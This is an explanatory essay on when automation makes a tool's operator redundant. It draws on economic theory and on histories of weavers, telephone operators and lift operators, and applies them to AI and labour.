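# When a tool no longer needs its operator: automation, redundancy and human skill

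## What it means for an operator to be redundant

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Its effect on a tool's operator, the person who runs, steers or checks the tool while it works, depends on whether the tool still needs one. A better hammer makes a carpenter more valuable because the carpenter builds more in a day and is still needed to swing it, whereas a driverless car doesn't need a driver. The question is at what point a better tool stops making its operator more useful and makes the operator unnecessary, and what then happens to the operator's job, pay and skill.

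The idea that a tool might not need an operator is much older than automatic machines. In the first book of the *Politics* (1999 edition), Aristotle divided instruments into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the look-out man, and he counted slaves among the living. On his account, servants are needed only because tools cannot move by themselves. If shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

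Karl Marx returned to the matter in 1858, in the notebooks that became the *Grundrisse*. By then British mills were full of self-acting machinery, and the economist David Ricardo had already conceded that machinery could injure workers. In Marx's account, employers divide a craft into simpler and simpler motions until the worker moves so mechanically that a mechanism can replace him, and his skill loses its value. The worker remains, but he "steps to the side of the production process" and becomes its "watchman and regulator". In another passage, Marx describes this kind of labour as "indispensable but subordinate".

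So Aristotle's servant has gone home, while Marx's watchman still comes to work every morning. The word "redundant" is too loose to separate them.

### Three senses of redundancy

An operator is technically redundant when the tool alone does at least as well as the tool with a person. A machine that beats every human at a task may still do better with a person's help, as chess computers did for a few years, in which case its operator is not technically redundant. An operator is economically redundant when what they add is worth less than they cost to employ. Someone who is redundant in both senses may still keep the job for as long as an institutional requirement, such as a law, contract or custom, keeps a person in the process.

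In a hypothetical example, a translator checks contracts translated by a program that leaves ten serious errors in every thousand pages. She corrects four of them, so she is not technically redundant. Each error costs her firm $100 on average, so her corrections are worth $400, but the three weeks she spends reading cost $3,000. She is therefore economically redundant. If each error cost $1,000, she would be worth employing, even though neither she nor the program had changed. Even at $100 an error, the firm would keep her if courts accepted translated contracts only with a sworn translator's signature. If a later version of the program left only two errors and she introduced as many mistakes as she corrected, she would be technically redundant too, but the firm would still need her signature.

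Whether the firm uses the program at all is a separate question. If the program cost more to run than the translator's wage, the firm would have her translate unaided. People can find paid work even in a world where machines outdo them at everything, through comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other things to make something than other producers would.

Skills can also become vestigial, meaning that people still have or teach them although they no longer change the outcome in normal work. Changing gear by hand is becoming a vestigial skill. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the labour economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google point out that most new drivers will never have to master a clutch. London cab drivers train for years to memorise the city's streets. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), Autor judged that navigation apps had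 made this knowledge "technologically obsolete and economically superfluous", although the cabs still had drivers.

The words "in normal work" matter in this definition because a pilot's ability to fly by hand makes no difference on most flights but may determine how a rare bad one ends. For that reason, Autor, in MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, wanted pilots to keep the skill. Autor and Manyika argue from such cases that automation has failed to deliver on its promise if an expert operator must stand by to prevent a catastrophe.

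### Tasks, bottlenecks and rivals

A machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that "every job is a bundle of tasks". A machine can take over one of these tasks while people keep the rest. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of a radiologist. AI may read mammograms better than the radiologist does, but the job has twenty-six other tasks, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. A 2018 study of 950 occupations by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates chatbots and coding agents, so it doesn't show what later machines will be unable to do.

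Whether the tasks left after automation protect a worker from redundancy depends on whether they are complements of the automated tasks or substitutes for them. Economists call two inputs complements if making one cheaper or better raises the value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. In Brynjolfsson's example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, so the bulldozer and its driver are complements.

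In the first, output is the smaller of two quantities:

Y = min(y1, y2)

In a workshop that makes tables, a cutter working by hand can cut parts for 5 tables a day, and an assembler can put together 20. The workshop therefore makes 5 tables a day, and the assembler is idle three quarters of the time. Then the owner buys a machine that cuts parts for 100 tables a day. The machine replaces the cutter, and output rises to 20 tables, the most the assembler can put together. Losing the assembler for a day would have reduced output by 5 tables before, and would now reduce it by 20. A second assembler would have added nothing before, and would now add another 20 tables a day. Assembly has become the bottleneck, the task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

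The size of the improvement matters a good deal. If the machine had cut parts for only 6 tables, the cutter would still have lost the work, but output would have risen by just one table. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues more generally that, because of bottlenecks and prices, automation can be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

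The second formula is a plain sum:

Y = y1 + y2

Here the machine and the carpenter each make whole tables. At first each makes 5 a day, so total output, Y, is 10. An improved machine makes 100, which raises Y to 105. The carpenter still makes 5, now less than a twentieth of the total, and no other work in the workshop depends on his. If the machine can make five extra tables for $20, the owner has no reason to pay the carpenter more than $20 a day, whatever he earned before.

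In his MIT lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Autor gives the same contrast for a whole economy, with compute (the computing capacity used to run AI systems) in place of the machine. As long as some tasks need people, he writes output, here for a single group of workers, as

Y = Q^(1−α) × L^α

where Q is compute, L is human labour and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. One more worker adds αY/L, an amount that grows in step with output. Say α is one half and the economy has 100 units of each input. Output is 100 and one more worker adds 0.5. Raise compute to 400 and output doubles to 200, and one more worker now adds 1.

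Once machines can do every task, α falls to zero and the formula turns into a sum:

Y = A × (Q + κL)

A is the productivity of compute, and κ is the amount of compute that would do one worker's work. One more worker adds Aκ to output, however large the amount of compute, Q, becomes. With A at 1 and κ at 0.5, a hundred workers produce a third of all output when compute is 100 and a ninth when it is 400. The workers are as capable as before, but the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, shrinks towards nothing as compute grows. If engineers find a way to do the same work with less compute, κ falls and the worker's value falls with it. Autor calls people "merely an additive term" in this setting, which the economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled in detail.

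The bottleneck formula also helps explain why the self-acting shuttle did not do what Aristotle expected. Autor and Thompson observe that slavery did not end, even nominally, until more than 150 years after the invention of the power loom. The loom mechanized weaving, but cotton was still picked by hand. Faster spinning and weaving raised demand for raw cotton. In the American South, this made the enslaved people who picked it more valuable to their owners, though the pickers themselves gained nothing from being the bottleneck.

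Free workers can miss out as well, for a milder reason. If anyone can do the remaining task, the employer need not pay much for it. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that looked equally exposed to computers forty years ago. Software took filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what remained, and the clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had been the hard part, and left counting and stocking. Wages fell by 13% and employment grew by 175%. The growth of online retail surely accounts for some of that hiring, so the figure does not measure the effect of scanners alone. Still, inventory clerks kept their jobs while their expertise lost its value, and employment figures alone would show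 only the growth in jobs.

An AI tool can make skilled workers redundant or help them do harder work, even within the same trade. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI systems for aircraft mechanics, who in the United States need federal certification and earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. One system directs an untrained person through each repair, so airlines would have little reason to keep paying for certified skill. The other takes a trained mechanic's photographs and readings, suggests what to test next and fills in the paperwork, which lets the mechanic take on harder faults. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that even this second system may hurt some mechanics, because it lets novices compete for work that only veterans used to get.

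### The lever and the trap

Autor argues in a 2024 essay that tools "generally aren't substitutes for expertise but rather levers for its application". A tool makes it easier to get an intended result, so it is most useful to someone who knows what result to aim for. A nail gun saves a roofer hours but may seriously injure a hobbyist. Autor imagines following a free instructional video to replace the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house, then discovering partway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one shown. An electrician could have made use of the video, but Autor would risk a shock or a fire.

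He also argues that the most important inventions did not automate anything. Radar and two-way radio took no work from air traffic controllers, who could do little more than watch the sky without them. He grants that the London cabbies are a counterexample, and he says his thesis is about what is attainable rather than a forecast.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider the objection that an AI able to act as an expert can simply replace the expert. They concede that it sometimes will, but think that in many more cases it will not, because automation has to be nearly flawless to be useful, while a stethoscope or a laser level can help its user despite being far from infallible. This argument is sound for unreliable machines, but it weakens as they become more reliable, and some of the evidence for it has already changed. In early 2024 Autor cited the failure to deliver driverless cars as evidence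 of how hard it is to automate work in unpredictable surroundings. Eighteen months later he and Manyika wrote that AI provided autonomous taxi services in some cities.

Brynjolfsson is more worried about bargaining power. Workers whose knowledge is essential to production can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions, and their employer cannot own what is in their heads. But a firm can own software, copy it and concentrate control of it in a few hands. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. Brynjolfsson objects that researchers made imitation their goal, because a machine designed to imitate workers is a substitute for them. He uses the term "Turing Trap" for a situation in which people who have lost their economic power no longer have the political power to improve their position.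 He grants that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but people who lived on their share would have little power to object if the owners of the machines changed their minds.

He thinks incentives push people towards the trap. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they already know it can be done, and managers like to swap a machine into an existing task because the saving is easy to measure. The American tax code has the same effect, since the top federal rate in 2021 was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. He also considers the preference for imitation unambitious. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and clay pots, but their sick would still have been treated with chanting.

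The two economists hardly differ on the historical record. Brynjolfsson also holds that for most of the past two centuries, tools that extended what workers could do mattered more than tools that replaced them, and he points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. But he doubts that the pattern will last. In 2025 he and two colleagues found that employment had fallen more for young workers in occupations with high exposure to AI, but not in those with low exposure, a result that Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* summarises. This is a correlation, but it fits his worry better than it fits the view that tools mainly extend what workers can do. Autor's view has shifted too. He and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040, and in one of their two scenarios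 human labour has lost all its scarcity value.

The history of particular trades can provide evidence for one position over the other. If tools are levers, experts in a trade that gets a powerful new tool should keep their jobs and be paid well for as long as the work includes cases the tool cannot handle. If Brynjolfsson is right, their pay and influence should start to fall once the tool imitates them well enough for an employer to threaten to do without them, which can happen while they still improve the result. A trade may also move from one condition to the other. Autor and Thompson think the key question for forecasting is where people and machines will continue to work better together, and where their partnership is only "a brief waystation" before full automation.

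## Hand-loom weavers and factory weavers

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. British inventors mechanized spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 with the spinning machine that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 by about 1795.

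Yarn was suddenly cheap, but looms had not improved nearly as much as spinning machines, so weaving became the bottleneck, as assembly did in the workshop that makes tables. Weavers did well from about 1780 to 1800, when by some accounts a weaver worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. Many spinners who had lost their work to the machines took up weaving, because a loom cost little, fitted into a cottage and was easy to learn. The number of hand-loom cotton weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

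Then came the power loom, which ran on water or steam in a factory. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce employment figures that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Factory workers in cotton (spinning and weaving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
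| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Hand weavers' average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence by 1830, although the trade still looked healthy in 1820 if judged only by the number of weavers. Factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning for help and had some reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that unsympathetic observers described the same decline.

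The dates only partly support the usual account, which blames the power loom for this collapse. By 1820 hand weavers' wages had already fallen by almost three fifths, yet the 240,000 hand weavers faced competition from only 11,000 factory weavers. According to the historian David Landes, the power loom was hardly faster than the hand loom in the first decade of the century. Much of the early fall in wages probably came from the many newcomers whom the good years had drawn into an easily learned trade. The power loom better explains why wages kept falling after 1820, when they might otherwise have recovered.

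### The ceiling on the hand weaver's wage

Landes estimates that by the mid-1820s a power loom wove up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and that one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. The power loom itself was not expensive. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) cites British prices of £7 to £10 for a hand loom and £9 for a power loom, although the power loom also needed a factory and a source of power.

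Like the carpenter competing with the table-making machine, the hand weaver could earn no more for weaving a piece of cloth than a mill would spend on weaving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mill spends 20 shillings a week on a pair of looms, including the operator's wage, and weaves 10 pieces of cloth. Each piece costs 2 shillings to weave. A hand weaver who finishes two pieces a week can then earn at most 4 shillings, however good he is. If better looms let the mill weave 20 pieces for the same money, his limit drops to 2 shillings. In general,

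highest weekly wage = pieces woven by hand in a week × the mill's cost per piece

Weavers could counter this limit only by weaving more. By the 1830s, they were generally thought to work perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833, more than 4 of which went on loom repairs, rent and similar costs.

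The ceiling on hand weavers' pay fell gradually because mills took time to build. While the mills could not supply the whole market, cloth could sell for roughly what hand weavers charged, and mill owners kept the difference between that price and their own lower costs. As more mills opened, cheap cloth became more plentiful and the price fell. But each cut in the hand weaver's rate also made the next power loom a slightly worse investment, since the owner was comparing it with cheaper labour. Ricardo wrote in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that "machinery and labour are in constant competition", and that employers often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise. Low pay therefore kept hand weaving in business for decades after a better machine existed.

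Landes says hand weavers accepted the pay out of "obstinacy and tenacity", because they would not trade their independence for factory discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson described how families weaving at home worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat, all of which they stood to lose in a factory. But Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that few factory jobs were open to them. In 1820 Britain's weaving factories had one job for every twenty-two hand weavers, and the owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Later figures support this explanation, since the number of hand weavers fell from 213,000 in 1833 to 53,000 in 1847, once factory jobs became plentiful. Some of that fall must be old weavers dying while their children found other work, and the totals don't distinguish them from weavers who left for the factories.

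The hand weaver lost his living to another worker, often a woman or a child, who had a better tool, the power loom. The power loom still needed an operator, so this was not a case of a tool making its operator redundant.

### What the factory weaver did

The power loom took over the repetitive motions of weaving: lifting the threads, throwing the shuttle between them, beating each new thread into place and winding up the cloth. It could not replace an empty bobbin, tie a broken thread or free a jammed shuttle, and it produced no cloth until a weaver did. According to Bessen, a new weaver might keep a loom running only a fifth of the time and took six months or more to become proficient.

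He followed this learning in the payroll records of the Lawrence Company, a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts. Each weaver there tended 1.8 looms on average in 1835 and 3.4 in 1855. The looms were largely the same ones, and each produced about as much cloth per hour as before, so output per weaver had risen by about four fifths. The hardest step came in 1842, when the mill went from two looms per weaver to three during a depression. Even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, and Lowell's mills slowed their looms by about 15%. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their old speed.

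Bessen argues that the mill driving its weavers harder cannot alone explain the rise in output per weaver. The weavers had the strongest incentive in the summer of 1842, when they had the extra loom and the mill had not yet cut the rate per piece, but their output did not peak then. It rose in 1844, after they had had time to learn. He grants that they may also have worked harder, and this is difficult to separate from learning, since learning to mind a third loom itself takes effort. He has a stronger case against unrecorded inventions, which he estimates added at most 0.3% a year to output per weaver, when the actual growth was 2.9%. The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), attributes much of the nineteenth-century growth in output per hour to better workers, who needed to spend less time watching the looms.

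The weavers received little of this gain. Their hourly wage was only 9.6% higher in 1855 than in 1835. Their skill raised output by four fifths, but the mill could train another weaver in it within months, so it gave them little bargaining power.

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) used an American government survey from 1899 that compared hand and machine production. They found that powered machinery reduced the skill that work required, but accounted for only 7% to 15% of the loss of skill in their sample.

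Japanese records show what happened inside individual firms when they bought power looms, which British and American records rarely do. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025), in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, traced 1,317 silk-weaving factories in Fukui Prefecture between 1904 and 1914, as the number of power looms there rose from almost none to more than 7,000. They compared factories that adopted the looms with others in the same town or village that did not. Adopters hired about 50% more men, mainly to install and maintain the machines, and kept about as many women weavers as before. Output per weaver at least doubled, while wages rose by about 10%.

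Across the industry, though, the number of women employed fell by 20% to 30%. The losses came from low-wage, unproductive factories that closed because they could not match the adopters' prices or pay enough to keep their staff. Fukui's weavers already worked in factories before the power loom arrived, which made the change easier for them than for a Lancashire cottager. One contemporary noted that workers trained on hand looms adapted to power looms better than others. Even so, the pattern helps to reconcile the British case with the American one. A weaver had a good chance of keeping her job if her employer bought power looms, and was most at risk of losing it if her employer did not.

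### When cheaper cloth means more jobs

A weaver in the United States in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802. If Americans had kept buying the same amount of cloth, weaving it would have taken less than a twenty-fifth of the labour. But employment in cotton textiles grew for most of the century because sales grew faster than output per worker.

The number of jobs is the quantity sold multiplied by the labour needed for each unit. If a mill needs 100 weavers to make a million yards a year and an improvement halves the labour per yard, the same output takes 50 weavers. The mill needs 75 if sales rise to a million and a half, and 100 again if they reach two million. Sales must therefore more than double for employment to rise. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles grew nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century,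 while consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold. By these figures, the industry came to need more than three times as much labour as at the start.

The link between the two quantities is the price. If competition forces mills to pass on their savings, and labour is the only cost, the price of a yard is the wage divided by output per worker:

p = w / A

Employment is the demand for cloth at that price divided by output per worker:

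L = D(p) / A

The effect of a rise in A on L depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With wages held constant, a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, so employment rises by about 0.5% if ε is 1.5 and falls by about 0.5% if ε is 0.5. The price of cloth also covers raw cotton and looms, so a saving in labour lowers the price by less than this formula implies. Demand must then respond more strongly to price for employment to stay the same.

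Bessen explains the change in demand using an observation by the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit that people value the same good differently in different uses. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys one set of clothes. When the price falls, they buy a second set and eventually curtains. While most people still can't afford cloth for most uses, a price cut increases sales greatly. Once they have nearly all the cloth they want, another price cut increases sales only a little. ε then drops below one, and each further improvement in the machinery reduces employment.

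The American industry reached that stage in the twentieth century. Makers of broadwoven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing employment across rich countries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He found similar curves in American steel and car making, with later peaks, and his model reproduces all three using only output per worker to predict demand. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen 2019), the published version, describes a growth phase lasting a century or more. The length of that phase depended on how little cloth people had when it began, so a trade that automates after its customers already have most of what they want should have a much shorter one.

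The rule also assumes that the machine still needs an operator. Bessen deliberately leaves out complete automation, which he considers rare. If weaving a yard of cloth requires no labour, even a hundredfold increase in sales creates no work for weavers.

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew that opinion two years later in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*.

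His earlier view had already allowed for job losses. He had considered a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings when people want only twice as many. Half of the stocking makers would lose their jobs, as the rule above predicts. He now gave up his earlier assumption that the capital which used to pay them would still exist and that its owner would use it to hire them for something else.

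Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who produces food and other necessities. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, the owner lives on the £2,000 profit, and £13,000 is left to pay wages the following year. Then the owner has half of the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages. He loses nothing by the change, since his total capital is still £20,000 and a smaller workforce with the machine can earn him the same £2,000 a year. But he can now employ less than half as many people, and the rest, Ricardo wrote, "would become redundant". Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

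Ricardo was right about the hand weavers, but his first example does not describe how they lost their living. In it, workers suffer because the country produces fewer goods once the machine is built. The cotton industry, however, grew. Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and the industry employed more people in 1833 than in 1806. The hand weavers became poor because they faced competitors who could make more cloth for less. Ricardo's second example is closer to their case. A farmer gives horses the food that used to feed fifty men, and gets a larger harvest. Here Ricardo accepted that total output could rise while the demand for labour fell.

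It is not certain that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes the change to his seeing their wages collapse. In their longer paper, Acemoglu and Johnson say only that this is likely. Ricardo rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, and from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting. But nobody has found the moment when he changed his view, and the chapter never mentions hand-loom weavers.

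He did not want to discourage machinery, either. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought that in practice machines arrive gradually and owners pay for them largely out of new savings. Cheaper goods would allow more saving, which would in time employ more people. Employment in British cotton supported his view in the long run, since the industry had more workers in 1862 than in 1833, even with the hand weavers almost gone. But the recovery was slow. On the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, real wages across the British economy did not clearly begin to rise until well into the 1830s, when a weaver who was twenty in 1806 would have been approaching fifty. The economic historian Gregory Clark's prices put the improvement earlier.

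Ricardo's last reason for welcoming machines was that capital would go abroad if a country resisted them. Capital kept at home would always employ somebody, he argued, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That was true of every loom in Lancashire and Lowell. In a private letter of 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour.

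## Telephone operators, lift operators and bank tellers

Power looms needed weavers to tie their broken threads, but the automatic telephone exchange, which spread through American cities after 1919, connected local calls without an operator. It put most of the young women who worked at the switchboards out of a job. The number of bank tellers, by contrast, grew for years after banks installed cash machines.

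### At the switchboard

Early telephones had no dial. A caller's line lit a small lamp on a switchboard at the local exchange, and an operator asked which number the caller wanted. A typical exchange had up to 10,000 lines, and the operator connected two of them by plugging a wire into the board. In larger places she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at busy times an operator who answered callers might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and one who completed connections 800 to 1,000. The answering operator also timed each call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections or sorted out calls that had gone wrong.

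AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, wanted operators with a pleasing voice, legible handwriting and patience with irritable customers. It hired almost entirely young white women, and no Black operators until after 1940. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators in 1920. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point, perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900.

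Automatic switching divided the operator's task between the caller and a machine. The caller dialled the number, and each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange to connect the two lines. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, would call only the machine's half automation. He argues that self-service, such as the airport kiosk where travellers print their own tickets, changes who does the work without necessarily reducing it. That distinction is fair for an economist adding up hours of labour, but it made no difference to the operator, because callers did their half without pay.

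Telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. These calls were harder to handle, so the operators who stayed tended to be older and more experienced.

### After the cutover

Telephone companies converted most smaller cities in a single event, the cutover. Preparation took two or three years, but on the night of the cutover technicians cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new equipment in only a few minutes. The timing varied widely. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939.

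Feigenbaum and Gross used this variation to measure how the machines affected the women. They worked out the cutover dates from company records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, and studied 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had converted by 1940. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. They also checked that, before the cutovers, young women's employment had followed similar trends in the cities that converted and those that did not.

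Individual operators were harder to follow from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used family trees on a public website, where amateur genealogists had already traced many of these women. With these they could find about 27,000 operators again ten years later. They compared each one with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere.

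After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Women who already had the job were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators at the next census than they would have been without the cutover. Because most operators left within ten years anyway, this drop represents roughly a third of those who would otherwise have stayed.

Women over 25, many of whom had made a career of the work, lost the most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any paid job a decade later. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those who had been through a cutover were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid 5% to 6% less on average. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so these figures are based on women's typical earnings in each occupation, not the former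 operators' own pay. They would not show the loss of a woman who found similar work for a worse employer.

A government survey from the time shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found other work in shops, offices and a few factories, or on private switchboards. The other 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

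The next generation did much better. Young women reaching working age in cities that had converted were as likely to have a job as those in cities that had not. Among those who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial jobs rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often went into offices, where pay was similar to an operator's, and teenagers into restaurants, where it was lower.

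The finding of no overall loss is less certain than it looks. Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women in the group, while their total employment rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. A loss as large as the number of operator jobs removed is unlikely, but the data can't quite exclude it at the usual 5% level. The growth in typing and restaurant work makes the optimistic reading more believable, because a general recovery in employment would not obviously have favoured the jobs most similar to operator work.

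Feigenbaum and Gross think those jobs appeared because other employers found uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. A doctor who had never been able to get a stenographer, for example, could now hire one. They found that most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports this explanation, but they found no such pattern for waitresses. Cheaper cloth had created work for weavers by raising sales, but nothing similar happened with telephones. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

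This recovery depended on conditions that not every displaced worker can count on. Office work was expanding, and employers preferred to fill those jobs with young white women, the same group AT&T had hired. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, cutovers did reduce young women's employment.

### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic exchange in 1889. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was sending Strowger's customers to her husband. AT&T put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

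AT&T initially delayed automation partly because its tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the larger obstacle was that AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, bills and prices on the assumption that an operator would answer every call. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not dial a name. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers on the dial, so that callers could enter the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to distribute new telephones, rewire exchanges, find another way to time calls and teach the public to dial.

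They capture the problem in a small model. Take one activity that depends on switching, such as billing, and suppose that each of the two can run by hand or by machine. The running cost of the activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2)(s + b) − βm

where s is 1 if switching is automatic and 0 if it is manual, and b is the same for billing. α is the saving from automating both. β is the saving from using methods that fit together, and m is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. Say α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With both done by hand, the cost is 0.85. If the company automates switching alone, it saves 0.1 on switching but loses the 0.15 that came from a good fit, and the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost drops to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than half of α, automating one task on its own makes things worse, even with a machine that does that task more cheaply than a person. The company has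 to change everything together, and that is worthwhile only if the savings also cover the cost of the new equipment.

This helps to explain why AT&T took thirty years to begin, but not why it took another sixty to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow conversion mainly to the size of towns. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for a hundred subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a network grew. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to remove the need for 70% to 80% of operators, but they recommended it only for large cities. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted, compared with 7% of those outside the top five hundred. Catalina had only about 2,000 people when it converted.

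The evidence on size is strong. The argument about fit is harder to test because it rests mostly on the company's own records, although the mix of staff at AT&T's exchanges did shift toward clerks, mechanics and engineers after they converted. Some of the first buyers of Strowger's system were small rural companies outside AT&T, which is hard to explain by size. They wanted it because they could not afford an operator all night, so the alternative was often no service at all. They also had far less existing business to redesign.

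Regulators let AT&T raise its rates to pay for new equipment, which should have encouraged it to convert to automatic switching, so being a price-regulated monopoly may not explain why it was slow. Britain's state-run telephone service took from 1912 to 1976 to convert, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991.

Dial telephones spread slowly, so national figures hid the loss of operators' jobs in the places that adopted them. The American telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. Employment collapsed where dial service had arrived, but growth in places that did not yet have it more than made up for the loss.

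### The one occupation that disappeared

A lift operator drove the car with a lever, stopped it level with the floor and opened the doors. Once lifts could do all this automatically, the passenger only had to press a button. Bessen checked which of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. Many had gone, but lift operator was the only one whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting their services, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 occupations disappeared because of falling demand and five because of obsolescence.

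Fox News, citing the broadcaster NPR, dates the automatic lift to 1900 and reports that Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable using one. If so, custom, an informal institutional requirement, kept many lift operators in work after lifts could run without them. Receptionists and security guards took over some of the operators' work, greeting visitors and telling them where to go, according to the trade magazine ECN (2019).

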